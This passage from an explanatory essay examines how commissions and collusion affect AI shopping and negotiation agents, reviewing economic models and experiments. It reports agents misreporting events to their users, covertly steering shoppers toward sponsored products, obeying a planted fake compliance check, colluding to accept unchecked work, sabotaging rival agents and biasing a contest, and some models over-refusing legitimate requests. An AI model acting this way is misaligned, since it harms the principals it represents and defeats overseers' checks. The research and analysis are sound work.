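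One of their numerical examples shows how strong this punishment can be. If its figures are read as thousands of dollars, a sale is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $5,000 to the seller, and completing it costs the brokers nothing. Each buyer wants one particular house, and a broker can represent at most a fifth of the buyers and a sixth of the sellers. Even if there are an enormous number of brokers, they can sustain commissions of about $1,667 from the buyer and $5,000 from the seller, which together take 83% of what the sale is worth to the two of them.

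A buyer who uses an ordinary broker has access to every house and gains $1,333. A discount broker that the others shun can offer at most a one-in-six chance of finding the right house, so to match the ordinary broker, a purchase through it has to be worth six times as much to the buyer, or $8,000. The house provides only $3,000 of that. The discount broker would have to pay the buyer the other $5,000, which is everything it collects from the seller, so it has no reason to offer the discount.

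The other brokers lose some business when they shun the discounter, so they need a reason to do it. In the model, if they all refuse to work with it, they continue to charge profitable commissions, though lower ones than before. If any of them works with it, competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Adding brokers reduces the business each one gives up by shunning and its share of later profits in the same proportion, so a discount factor of one-half is enough to sustain the shunning however many brokers there are. In the numerical example, where the discount factor is 0.75, the threat of a future price war would deter discounting without shunning only if there were no more than about 24 brokers.

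*Not from Concentrate* (Barry, Hatfield and colleagues, 2021) points out that more and smaller firms can even make this kind of collusion easier, because a small broker depends more on its rivals' cooperation and so suffers more if they withdraw it.

The model also explains why some rules help brokers. In 2019 ten US states banned buyers' agents from sharing their commission with the buyer. A discount broker may need to pay buyers to make up for the houses it can't show them, and the bans prevent this. In the numerical example, a ban would raise the highest sustainable commissions from about $6,667 to $7,500. Hatfield and colleagues quote an estate agent's remark, from a Justice Department lawsuit over Kentucky's ban, that without a ban the market would "turn into a bidding war". They also find that stopping sellers' agents from paying buyers' agents can reduce the total commission, even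 if buyers then pay more themselves.

In the model, shunning could keep commissions high, but Hatfield and colleagues did not test whether it actually does. Shunning also depends on features that many markets lack. If a buyer would be happy with any of a hundred houses, a shunned broker may be able to find one among its own sellers. A travel agent can sell tickets for nearly every airline without another agent's help, and drivers can work for several ride-hailing companies, so these markets offer little scope for shunning.

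A shopping agent that buys phone cases directly from shops is more like the travel agent. The danger is greater for agents that trade unusual items, such as houses or used machinery, and can reach the other principal only through another operator's agent. Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse, so a company can shut an agent out, but that was one company's refusal, and no evidence connects it to discounting a commission.

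### Contracts that the other side can see

A principal can also use an agent's pay to influence what the other side does. Suppose each phone-case shop publicly promises to pay its pricing agent for charging $30, or for matching the other shop's price if that price is lower. If one shop changed its agent's contract to make it charge $29, the other shop's agent would match that price. The first shop would then earn $199.50 instead of $200, so it has no reason to make the change. This holds even if the shops care little about future profits, because the contracts make the other agent respond in the same period.

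Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove a general version of this idea, which economists call strategic delegation. In their game, principals choose contracts for their agents, everyone learns the contracts, and the agents then play. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no principal could do better without another doing worse. They show that suitable contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the game's only equilibrium in which everyone acts in their own interest at every stage. The matching contracts above don't rule out other equilibria, because the agents could also match each other at $20.

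The contracts have to be visible to the other side. If one shop secretly pays its agent to charge $29, the other agent won't respond because it can't see the contract, and the first shop can take nearly all the profit. Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* cites a 1991 result by Michael Katz that delegation loses most of its strategic effect when contracts are secret. A public contract has the same weakness if a principal can later change it in secret.

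Polo and Tedeschi argue that private changes need not destroy the effect. They assume that private side payments waste some money and that larger ones waste more. The principals can then write the public contract so that changing it privately always costs more than it brings in, even if the waste is very small. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that renegotiation can even help two competing firms cooperate, as long as it is public and happens before the agents start to compete. The owners can then earn the maximum combined profit.

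Visible contracts can also make competition fiercer. Suppose two firms choose how many units to sell, each unit costs $40, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the two firms sell. If the owners choose, each firm sells 20 units at $60 and earns $400. Now suppose the owners hire managers whose pay can depend only on revenue and costs. Each owner wants a manager who sells aggressively, because the rival will then sell less. In equilibrium, both owners base pay on revenue minus only 70% of costs. Each firm then sells 24 units, the price falls to $52, and each firm's profit falls to $288 before it pays its manager.

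Polo and Tedeschi show that if a manager's pay can also depend on the rival's profit, contracts can support any outcome that gives each owner at least as much as that owner could guarantee alone. One such outcome is the monopoly price of $70. An ordinary public fee, such as 5% of revenue, doesn't depend on what the rival does, so it is much less suited to collusion than a fee that rewards an agent when both firms do well.

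In the bicycle sale, any price from $60 to $100 is Pareto optimal, because changing it helps one principal and hurts the other. A visible fee can still affect which price the agents agree on. Suppose the seller publicly agrees to pay the operator of her agent half of any amount above $85 and nothing for a lower price. The buyer's agent can see that the seller's agent has no reason to accept $80, so it may offer $86. But the buyer could do the same by paying her own operator only for a price below $75. No price would then earn both operators a fee, and the agents might let a sale worth $40 in total to their principals fall through.

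## How an operator's commission reaches the agent's advice

Unlike an estate agent, who keeps part of the commission on a sale, a language model receives none of it, because the commission goes to its operator. The agent will give the same advice at a fee of 2%, 5% or zero unless someone changes the model, its instructions or the information it works from. A new commission may therefore have no effect on the advice on the day it begins. An agent built to earn commissions can also keep steering customers after the operator has stopped charging commission.

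### From the fee to the recommendation

Suppose again that a shopper is choosing between two equally good bicycles. One costs $75 and earns the operator $1.50, and the other costs $80 and earns it $4. The operator can tell the agent to recommend the more expensive one. The instruction would normally go in a prompt the shopper never sees. It might name the favored sellers, or list every seller's commission and ask the agent to earn as much commission as it can.

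Nobody has to write such an instruction. Suppose the operator tries two prompts on 1,000 shoppers each, and every shopper buys one of the two bicycles. With one prompt, 400 of them buy the $80 bicycle and the operator earns $2,500. With the other, which happens to make the agent recommend more expensive goods more strongly, 600 buy it and the operator earns $3,000. If the operator keeps whichever prompt earns more, it ends up with an agent that costs those shoppers another $1,000, perhaps without knowing why revenue rose. Training a model on rewards that depend on revenue could have a similar effect.

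A test that counted only completed purchases would find no difference between the two prompts, since each led to 1,000 purchases. Even when a test finds more sales, the increase could come either from better recommendations or from steering customers towards the wrong product, as Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart*.

The operator can also change what the agent sees without changing the agent itself. If the search tool returns only the $80 bicycle, even a loyal agent will recommend it. Other companies limit an agent's options too. Delta and United Airlines don't let agents make purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026), and the shops that take part in Google's Canadian service include Lululemon, Simons and selected Shopify merchants, according to MediaNews. An agent may therefore recommend the best option from a short list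 that its principal didn't help choose.

### What OpenAI charges

OpenAI has changed its charges for purchases through ChatGPT more than once. According to *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (Lagonsin, 2026), the 4% fee on Instant Checkout sales began in late January 2026 for Shopify merchants that opted in.

Few merchants joined. OpenAI then moved purchases to apps inside ChatGPT run by companies such as Instacart, Target, Expedia and Booking.com, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*. OpenAI lost some or all of the commission it had hoped to earn, but Booking.com and Expedia still earn commissions from hotels and airlines. An assistant whose operator has no stake in a booking may therefore still pass on recommendations from a company that does.

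ChatGPT Wallet has no transaction fee and is open only to Pro subscribers at first, so OpenAI's direct income from these users is their subscription. BusinessToday's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* reports that the shopper sees the merchant, items, total cost and card before approving each payment. This protects against unwanted purchases but helps less against steering, because those details don't include, for example, a cheaper bicycle that the agent passed over.

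OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), which announced Instant Checkout, said that ChatGPT considered whether merchants had enabled the feature when ranking them, in order to improve the shopper's experience. That reason is plausible, since buying without leaving the chat is convenient. But OpenAI would also have earned more by ranking those merchants higher, so one can't infer its motive from the ranking alone. OpenAI's terms also don't show what Google, Meta or the makers of negotiation software charge.

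### Telling an assistant to promote books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on what happens when an operator tells an assistant to promote particular products. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

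In the first experiment, the search page put sponsored books at the top. One version of the assistant also showed them first but described every book neutrally. Another used the same layout but was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The second experiment kept that instruction. Some participants got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, while others talked to an assistant that was told to hide what it was doing.

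Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score is the percentage of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
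| Neutral assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive assistant | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive assistant, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive assistant, hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The gap between 22.4% and 61.2% reflects two changes, from search to conversation and from neutral descriptions to persuasion. Replacing the search page with a neutral assistant raised the share by 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. Instructing the assistant to persuade raised it by another 34.4 points, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences among the five models. An operator can therefore greatly change what people choose by adding a few sentences to a prompt.

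The assistants did much of this by underselling the other books. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats to those books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly. They also wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book. Outright false claims were rare. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in the conversations where the caveats and flat descriptions were most one-sided. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics and may have used more of them on people who were easier to persuade. Still, an agent can steer a shopper this way without saying anything false, so checking its claims one at a time would miss much of the steering.

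With labels and a warning, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so labels may help somewhat. The groups with and without labels also came from separate experiments a few weeks apart.

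Most people didn't notice the steering. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive assistant without labels reported any bias, and they were usually right about which books it had promoted.

It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant had created real conviction. But most participants gave up a book for $1 when the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so many of them can't have valued their choice much. Sponsored books were also no worse than the others on average, because the researchers had picked them at random. A seller that pays a high commission may have a more expensive or worse product, and then the same persuasion would harm the buyer more. After participants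 learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

The experiment also covered only one shopping session and one kind of product, and participants weren't spending their own money. A shopper choosing a $2,000 laptop might look more carefully at the alternatives. But a real advertiser could match its products to each shopper's tastes, which would probably make the persuasion more effective.

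### Selling trips for commission

Liu's *TourMart* is about travel agencies, which earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. A small Qwen model played the agency's assistant and was told to maximise the agency's commission. It recommended a package to a simulated traveller, played by a second language model, and wrote a message about it. The second model read this message in one run and, in a separate run, read a bare factual description of the same package, giving the price, the commission rate and any extras.

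The model playing the traveller didn't decide whether to buy. It rated how well the package seemed to fit, how far it trusted the message, how risky the purchase seemed and how urgent it felt. A fixed formula then made the decision. For a package worth *v* to a traveller with budget *b*, at a price of *p*, the traveller accepted if

*v* − *p* + *m* ≥ *τb*

where *τ* sets how much the traveller has to gain, as a fraction of the budget, and *m* is the effect of the message:

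*m* = *b* × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency).

The formula limits *m* to 5% of the budget in either direction. Suppose a traveller has a budget of $1,000 and a package falls $10 short of what she requires. If the message raises her rating of the fit by 0.5, *m* rises by $15 and she accepts.

Liu compared the sales message with the factual description for 143 pairs of travellers and packages. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters played the traveller, it accepted only after the sales message in 12 pairs and only after the factual description in one, a net difference of 11 pairs, or 7.69 per 100. With a smaller Llama model as the traveller, the difference was 3.50 per 100, which was not significant. Liu later extended the Llama test to 270 pairs and found a significant difference of 2.96 per 100.

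The figure of 7.69 applies only to travellers for whom the decision was close. Liu selected packages that fell short of the traveller's threshold by at most 10% of the budget or exceeded it by at most 5%, because a message could not change the decision in clearer cases. The effect among all travellers would be smaller. The figure also depends on the formula, which Liu chose without fitting it to real bookings. When Liu tripled the weight of the message and doubled the limit on its effect, the difference rose to 10.49 per 100. Counting repeated appearances of the same traveller and package separately would also change the result.

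The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the commission, because a message written by a model differs from a bare description in length and style, whatever the model's goal. Liu had the assistant write other recommendations with an instruction to maximise the traveller's welfare, but didn't include them in this comparison. Those messages might have persuaded just as many people. Both runs used the same package, so the experiment measures how hard the assistant sold a trip, but not whether the commission changed which trip it recommended. The choice of trip may well matter more to the traveller.

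### When the marketplace steers the agent

A prominent advertisement can distract human shoppers. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that operate a web browser compare products more carefully. They built nine simulated marketplaces, for goods and services such as groceries, lodging and trainers, and gave the agents 52 shopping tasks. Each task had about 70 products, exactly one of which was best for the user.

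The agents completed every task in two versions of the marketplace, a neutral one and one that used eight common sales techniques to favor a random set of products that never included the best one. The techniques included paid placement, biased search rankings, countdown-style pressure and extra charges that appeared late in the purchase. The true prices and product details were the same in both versions, and the agents could find them before buying. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other.

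Some techniques had much larger effects than others. In the general shop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning always found the best product when the marketplace was neutral. Its success rate fell to 63.3% with sponsored placement alone and to 75.0% with biased rankings alone. All eight techniques together reduced it to 51.7%. With more reasoning, the same model's success rate against all eight was 90.0%, so better models and more computing time help.

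They helped much less in a larger catalogue. When Li and colleagues gave the same model tasks with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, it again found the best product 90.0% of the time in the neutral version, even with extensive reasoning. With the sales techniques switched on, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying something that met the user's basic requirements but wasn't the best.

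Prominence also affected how agents judged a product they had already seen. In one test, agents looked at an inferior product in its normal position in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When Li and colleagues moved it to a sponsored position near the top, agents looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, placing sponsored books first had little effect on human readers. The tasks were very different, since the readers chose by taste and the agents looked for a single best product. But the comparison gives no reason to expect an agent to resist paid placement better than its principal would.

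Li and colleagues undid much of the damage by having agents write down the user's requirements before browsing and giving them a tool for checking whether they had searched widely enough. These changes raised the score of a weaker version of GPT-5.6 in the general shop from 11.7% to 66.7%. Similar advice in the prompt, without the tool, raised it only to 30.0%.

In these experiments, the marketplace steered the agent, and the agent's operator had no stake in the sale. But an operator that supplies its agent's search results has the same control over order and prominence, and could use it without telling the agent about commissions. The 17.3% figure comes from a stress test in which every technique worked against the user at once, so it is not an estimate of how often agents fail on real shopping sites.

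Comparing several marketplaces doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that asks competing platforms for recommendations and learns how good an item was only after the user has consumed it. If every platform describes its item as a perfect match and the agent keeps no record of past exaggerations, the agent can do no better than choose at random.

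Keeping a record helps, but it takes time. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the user's usual platform offers items worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a new platform offers items worth 1, and eight others offer nothing of value. All ten claim to be perfect. Over the first five purchases, an agent that compares them gets its user at most 0.3 per purchase on average, less than the 0.5 from staying with the usual platform. Zheng and colleagues prove that the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

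### Two bargaining agents with different fees

None of these experiments varies an operator's fee, so none shows how fees affect two agents bargaining with each other. Salvi and colleagues told the assistant which books to promote, Liu told it to maximise commission, and the agents in *CAVEAT* had no fee to consider. The researchers also didn't select agents by revenue. That kind of selection may be the hardest influence for an outsider to find because it leaves no instruction behind.

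The bicycle sale would be enough for a first test. The seller's limit would stay at $60 and the buyer's at $100, and the same model would act for both. The researchers would give the operators flat fees in some runs, 5% commissions in others and equal shares of the gain in the rest. They would also vary what they tell the agents about the fees. Agents told nothing should reach the same average price under every type of fee. If merely mentioning a commission raised the price, the model would be serving its operator without instructions to do so.

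If the agents are told to maximise the operator's income, 5% commissions should push the price up towards $95, where the buyer gains almost nothing, while equal shares of the gain should keep the two agents opposed. Testing selection by revenue would take longer. The researchers would have to try many prompts for the buyer's agent, none mentioning a fee, and keep those that earned the most commission. They would then repeat this for several generations to see whether the buyer ended up paying more.

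## When agents on opposite sides of a deal fail their own principals

A buyer's agent can fail the buyer on its own, by favoring deals that earn its operator a fee, misreading its instructions or giving in too easily. Collusion against principals also requires the buyer's and seller's agents to coordinate, and economists have worked out when people in similar positions have reason to do so.

### What makes a side deal possible

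In economics, a side contract is a bargain that agents make behind a principal's back. Tirole (1986) analysed one in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, where a firm's owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the job is easy, which would let the owner demand more work for the same pay. The supervisor can't invent this evidence but can hide it, so the worker has a reason to pay for silence. The owner can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor at least as much for reporting the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. The threat of collusion therefore costs the owner money even if nobody pays a bribe.

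Holmström and Milgrom (1990) showed in *Regulating Trade Among Agents* that side contracts can also help a principal. Two workers who can see each other's effort can hold each other to a promise to work hard, which their employer could not do. But if they see only the results the employer already pays them for, their private bargains tend to weaken the incentives the employer has set. A worker who has agreed to split all bonuses with a colleague keeps only half of each one, and so has less reason to earn it.

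Both papers study agents that work for the same principal, but the reasoning also applies to a sale, where each agent works for a different principal. Two agents can gain from a side deal if it raises their combined reward, each can rely on the other to keep to it, and their principals can't see it.

Suppose the operator of the bicycle seller's agent earns 20% of the amount above $60, and the buyer's operator earns a flat fee of $4. Loyal agents would settle on $80. At $96, the seller's operator earns $7.20 instead of $4, so it can offer the buyer's operator half of the extra $3.20, or $1.60, to accept the higher price. The buyer pays $16 more, of which the operators share $3.20 and the seller keeps $12.80. If both fees rose with the price, both operators would benefit from a higher price even without a payment between them.

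The seller's operator pays only after the sale, so it could keep the whole $3.20, and no court would make it pay. If the two operators don't expect to deal with each other again, the buyer's operator should ignore the promise. If they deal regularly, the seller's operator gains an extra $1.60 today by breaking the promise but loses $1.60 on every later sale. Keeping the promise is worthwhile at a discount factor of at least 0.5, the same threshold as for the two phone-case shops. Operators whose agents meet many times a day would easily exceed that threshold.

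Secrecy is easier to achieve because the buyer doesn't know the seller's limit, so a price of $96 doesn't look suspicious. If being caught would cost the buyer's operator a client worth $50 in future fees, taking the $1.60 is profitable on average only when the chance of being caught is below 3.2%.

All of this describes the operators' incentives, which affect the agents only if someone has instructed or trained them to pursue their operators' income.

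### One operator with two clients

An operator with several clients can make a side deal without any payment. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same operator to buy identical bicycles from the same dealer. Each is willing to pay up to $100, and with loyal agents each would pay $80. Ana pays the operator 20% of the difference between $100 and her price, while Ben pays a flat fee of $4. The operator's agent offers to have Ben pay $95 if the dealer's agent lets Ana pay $70.

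The dealer collects $165 instead of $160, and the operator's fee from Ana rises from $4 to $6. Ana is $8 better off after the fee, and Ben is $15 worse off. No money passes between the operators, and each sale looks like an ordinary compromise. Ben could discover the trade only by comparing his price with Ana's, which he cannot see.

The operator might favor Ana even if both clients paid the same kind of fee. Ana might be a large company that would switch to another operator after a bad result, while Ben buys one bicycle every ten years.

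In this example, Ben's agent failed him, but the dealer's agent served the dealer well. The danger is greater if one operator represents both the buyer and the seller in a sale like this. The operator collects both fees, so it doesn't have to trust or pay a partner, and it can have the agents settle on whichever price earns it the most. This resembles the example of the phone-case shops that hire the same sales agent, except that here the operator's own clients may lose.

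In these examples, the agents can at least follow a plan. In experiments, language model agents often fail their principals for simpler reasons.

### Agents that exceed their limits

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over real products, such as electronics, vehicles and houses. They gave both agents the list price, the buyer's agent its principal's budget, and the seller's agent an estimate of the seller's cost. They told each agent to get the best price for its own side and to reject any deal above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost, respectively. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves, with 50 products and five budgets per product, ranging from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the list price.

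Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets in 0.36% of cases when they ran on GPT-4o-mini and in 11.76% when they ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Sellers' agents sold below cost in 0.31% of cases with OpenAI's o4-mini and in 7.91% with Qwen2.5-7B. No agent exceeded a budget that was at or above the list price. Many of the failures came from negotiations with very low budgets. In some of these, the budget was below the seller's cost, and both agents should have walked away because any sale would have put the buyer over budget or the seller below cost.

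Several models also paid more than the list price when the budget was 20% above it. Typically, the seller's agent asked about the budget early on, the buyer's agent revealed it despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary, and the seller's agent raised its price to match. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did this.

Agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, and average discounts differed by up to nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents stop bargaining once the price is within the budget. But part of the gap may exist because an agent whose budget is below the list price needs a discount to buy within budget.

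These failures look like mistakes rather than collusion, because the agents had opposed goals and no reward to share. Qwen2.5-7B did worst in both roles, overspending as a buyer and selling at a loss, which suggests that it generally has trouble refusing deals. Most of the stronger models broke their limits much less often and got better prices from weaker opponents.

### Agents that give in to the other side

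An agent can stay within its principal's limit and still give up most of her possible gain. It can also break the limit, as in an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), where an agent is selling a used car listed at $15,000. The owner would accept as little as $12,000 and has told the agent to keep that secret. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent tells him. He then offers $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts and adds that she is keen to sell.

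Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 tasks, each with three prompts. Another language model played the other side, and language-model judges decided whether the agent had harmed its principal. The harms included revealing secrets, giving in to pressure and hinting that the principal was desperate. An agent could also fail by refusing its principal's reasonable requests, so it couldn't get a good score by refusing everything.

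Nine of the models harmed their principals in less than 20% of runs on average. GLM-4.6 did so in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. But the three worst models failed mostly by being too cautious. They did not carry out a legitimate request in 67% of runs and leaked information in only 3%, so GPT-5's high failure rate is little evidence of how readily it would betray a principal. Among the nine better models, the two failures were about equally common, at 14% and 12%.

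Li and Shi attribute the concessions to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to defer to whoever is talking to them. Developers train the models to help the person in the conversation, who in a negotiation is the opponent. A seller's agent may therefore cut its price because the buyer asked it to. To the seller, this deference could look exactly like collusion.

The explanation is plausible, but Li and Shi didn't test it, for example by comparing a model with a less sycophantic version of itself. They do cite a case where a change in training affected how well a model bargained. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 to do business and resist hostile agents, and found that this training contributed to dishonest behaviour. It dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents for disputes over bills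 and subscriptions, so he has practical experience of the problem and a commercial interest in it.

### An opponent that can't collude

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on 1,435 scenarios such as refund claims, hospital bills and private sales. A simulated principal set a limit, answered questions, and sometimes made the limit stricter partway through. The opponent was a fixed program that couldn't offer or accept a side deal, so any failure was the agent's own.

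Liu counted a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reached an acceptable deal, or walked away when none was possible, without exceeding its authority or revealing protected information. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of scenarios. A simple set of rules succeeded in 92%, although Liu wrote the rules with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the principal, so a closed deal is weak evidence that an agent represented its principal well.

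Agents revealed the principal's limit far more often than they broke it. Depending on the model, they told the other side the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations and accepted a deal worse than the limit in 1% to 26%. Revealing the limit hurt the principal because the program then offered exactly that amount and refused to move. For example, the bicycle buyer would end up paying $100 if her agent mentioned that she was willing to pay that much. When Liu added a sentence revealing the limit to the rule-based agent's messages, its principal's average gain fell from 70% of the best attainable amount to nothing. The loss may be smaller against a real opponent, since language models often fail to exploit a limit they know.

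The program could also take control of some agents. In one scenario, it sent a message that looked like an automated compliance check and demanded the customer's passport number and home address. A Gemma model supplied both. Models obeyed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. An agent that does this works for the other side because it has failed to distinguish its principal's instructions from text written by an opponent, not because it was bribed or expects something in return.

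Liu's results provide a baseline for judging whether two live agents are colluding. If a buyer's agent reveals the buyer's limit to a fixed program, then revealing it to a seller's agent is not evidence of collusion.

### What agents tell their own users

A corrupt agent might also mislead its principal about the negotiation, for example by claiming that the other side has refused to compromise. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found agents doing this with no sign of corruption. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including the sale of a bicycle. In some runs, an agent worked from written preferences. In others, it could privately consult a simulated user, who had to approve the deal.

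Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. In 14.3% of these negotiations, they misreported events to the user, claimed to have done something they hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. The rate was 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, saying the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

An agent colluding with the seller might say the same thing. But if agents were misleading their users to benefit the other side, those users should have earned less, and Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between this misconduct and the user's payoff. Agents with a user were also more likely to make false statements to the other side, pressure it with invented deadlines or bring up terms that weren't open to negotiation. They did so in 5.5% of cases, compared with 2.6% for agents without a user. Because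 the agents misled both sides and gained nothing for either, they were probably confused rather than colluding.

It is less clear that being observed makes agents dishonest towards their users, because an agent with no user to talk to can't mislead one. In 8.6% of negotiations, agents did mislead users who took no real part and answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The users were simulated, and another language model identified the misconduct, so the rates might differ for real users.

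### Agents that accept each other's unchecked work

In the experiments described so far, one agent failed its principal without needing the other's cooperation. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), by contrast, studied two agents that broke a rule together in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. The agents did separate pieces of work and then checked each other's. The rule allowed them to accept work only after seeing the full record of how the other had done it, but they had no way to send each other that record. Their reward also usually favored acceptance. With most of the models tested, pairs of agents came to accept each other's work without the required evidence. Some pairs openly agreed to do this, while in others one agent quietly relaxed the rule on its own.

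The situation resembles Tirole's, although nobody was buying or selling anything. The person who set the rule relied on each agent to check the other, as the owner relies on the supervisor, and both agents let the checks lapse.

Cahyono (2026) used the same set-up in *Sticky Collusion* to find out what ends this behaviour. Cahyono waited until a pair of agents had begun accepting each other's unchecked work, saved their interaction history, and restarted from that point several times, changing one thing each time.

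Removing the reward often made little difference, even when Cahyono told the agents that it had stopped. A penalty had no clear effect unless a message also explained what the agents had done wrong, and even then it worked well on only one of three models. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy and stopped the reward, the replacement followed the rule, but the other agent usually kept accepting unchecked work. When the reward stayed in place, most pairs went back to accepting each other's work unchecked, often even when the replacement ran on another company's model.

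Erasing both agents' memories reliably ended the behaviour, although erasing only part of them often didn't. Letting the agents send complete records also reliably ended it, and they then rejected nearly all of the faulty work that Cahyono planted. In a separate test, agents that had mostly rejected each other's work began accepting it as soon as Cahyono changed the rule to allow this, so the agents had not simply been repeating their earlier decisions.

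Whether this is collusion depends on how the agents came to ignore the rule. A pair that openly agreed to ignore it had coordinated against the person who set it. In other pairs, each agent may only have learned a habit of accepting good work, which could earn it a reward whatever its partner did. Many agents kept accepting work from a newcomer that rejected theirs, so those agents were not trading favors. The rule was also unusually harsh, since agents could obey it only by rejecting everything.

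The same persistence would matter in trade, because an agent that remembers its past deals might keep conceding to a familiar partner after its operator has dropped the fee that encouraged the concessions. Cahyono tried to test persistence in two simulated markets, but the results were unusable. New agents in those markets didn't compete at the start, so Cahyono couldn't tell whether a pair was still colluding or just behaving as new agents would.

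### A contest that no user approved

Agents with conflicting instructions can also settle the conflict among themselves. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same computer program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and shutting down software. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

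In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how well the three versions performed and let the best one win. The agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the program, abandoning their users' instructions.

The agents coordinated, and two users didn't get what they asked for. But the agents had no shared reward to gain, and Anthropic doesn't report that they hid the contest from their users. All three users might have preferred a fair contest to endless sabotage if someone had asked them. The agents were wrong to agree to the contest without permission. In many of the other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to intervene, which left the decision with the people it affected.

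The contest suggests that side deals between AI agents could be easier to sustain than the discount-factor calculation implies. Two agents kept a promise to each other even though it meant failing their assigned task. No court could enforce the promise, and no one mentioned future dealings that depended on it. If agents tend to keep their word to one another even when this harms their principals, they may not need the threat of lost business to sustain a side deal. The evidence is weak because it comes from a few runs in which all the agents were copies of one model.

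### How to tell collusion from error

None of these experiments gave two opposed agents both a reward they could gain together and a way to split it, so none directly tested for a side contract. Measuring a principal's loss isn't enough to detect one, because a comparison like the one in *Colosseum* would show how much the bicycle buyer lost by paying $96, but not why the buyer's agent agreed to that price.

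A direct test could use the bicycle sale, with limits of $60 and $100. The researchers would tell each agent to represent its principal loyally, and that any points it collects are income for its operator. In the first version there would be no points. In the second, the seller's agent would earn a point for every dollar of the price above $80. In the third, it could also send some of its points to the buyer's agent. The buyer's agent would then gain from a high price only if the seller's agent paid it. The average prices might look like this:

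| Buyer's agent | No points | Points for the seller's agent | Points it can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Loyal | $80 | $84 | $84 |
| Colluding | $80 | $84 | $96 |

A careless buyer's agent pays too much in every version. A loyal one pays slightly more in the second and third, because the points make the seller's agent bargain harder. Only a colluding agent pays more when the seller's agent can share its points than when it has points but can't share them. The researchers could confirm collusion by checking whether the seller's agent offered points in exchange for a higher price and sent them after the sale.

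Researchers could then test the other two conditions for a side deal. If the agents know they will negotiate the sale of only one bicycle, the buyer's agent has less reason to trust a promise of later payment, so the price should fall. It should also fall if the agents know that their principals will read every message. Each sale should start with new agents or erased memories, since Cahyono's results suggest that a habit learned with a reward could carry over into sales without one.

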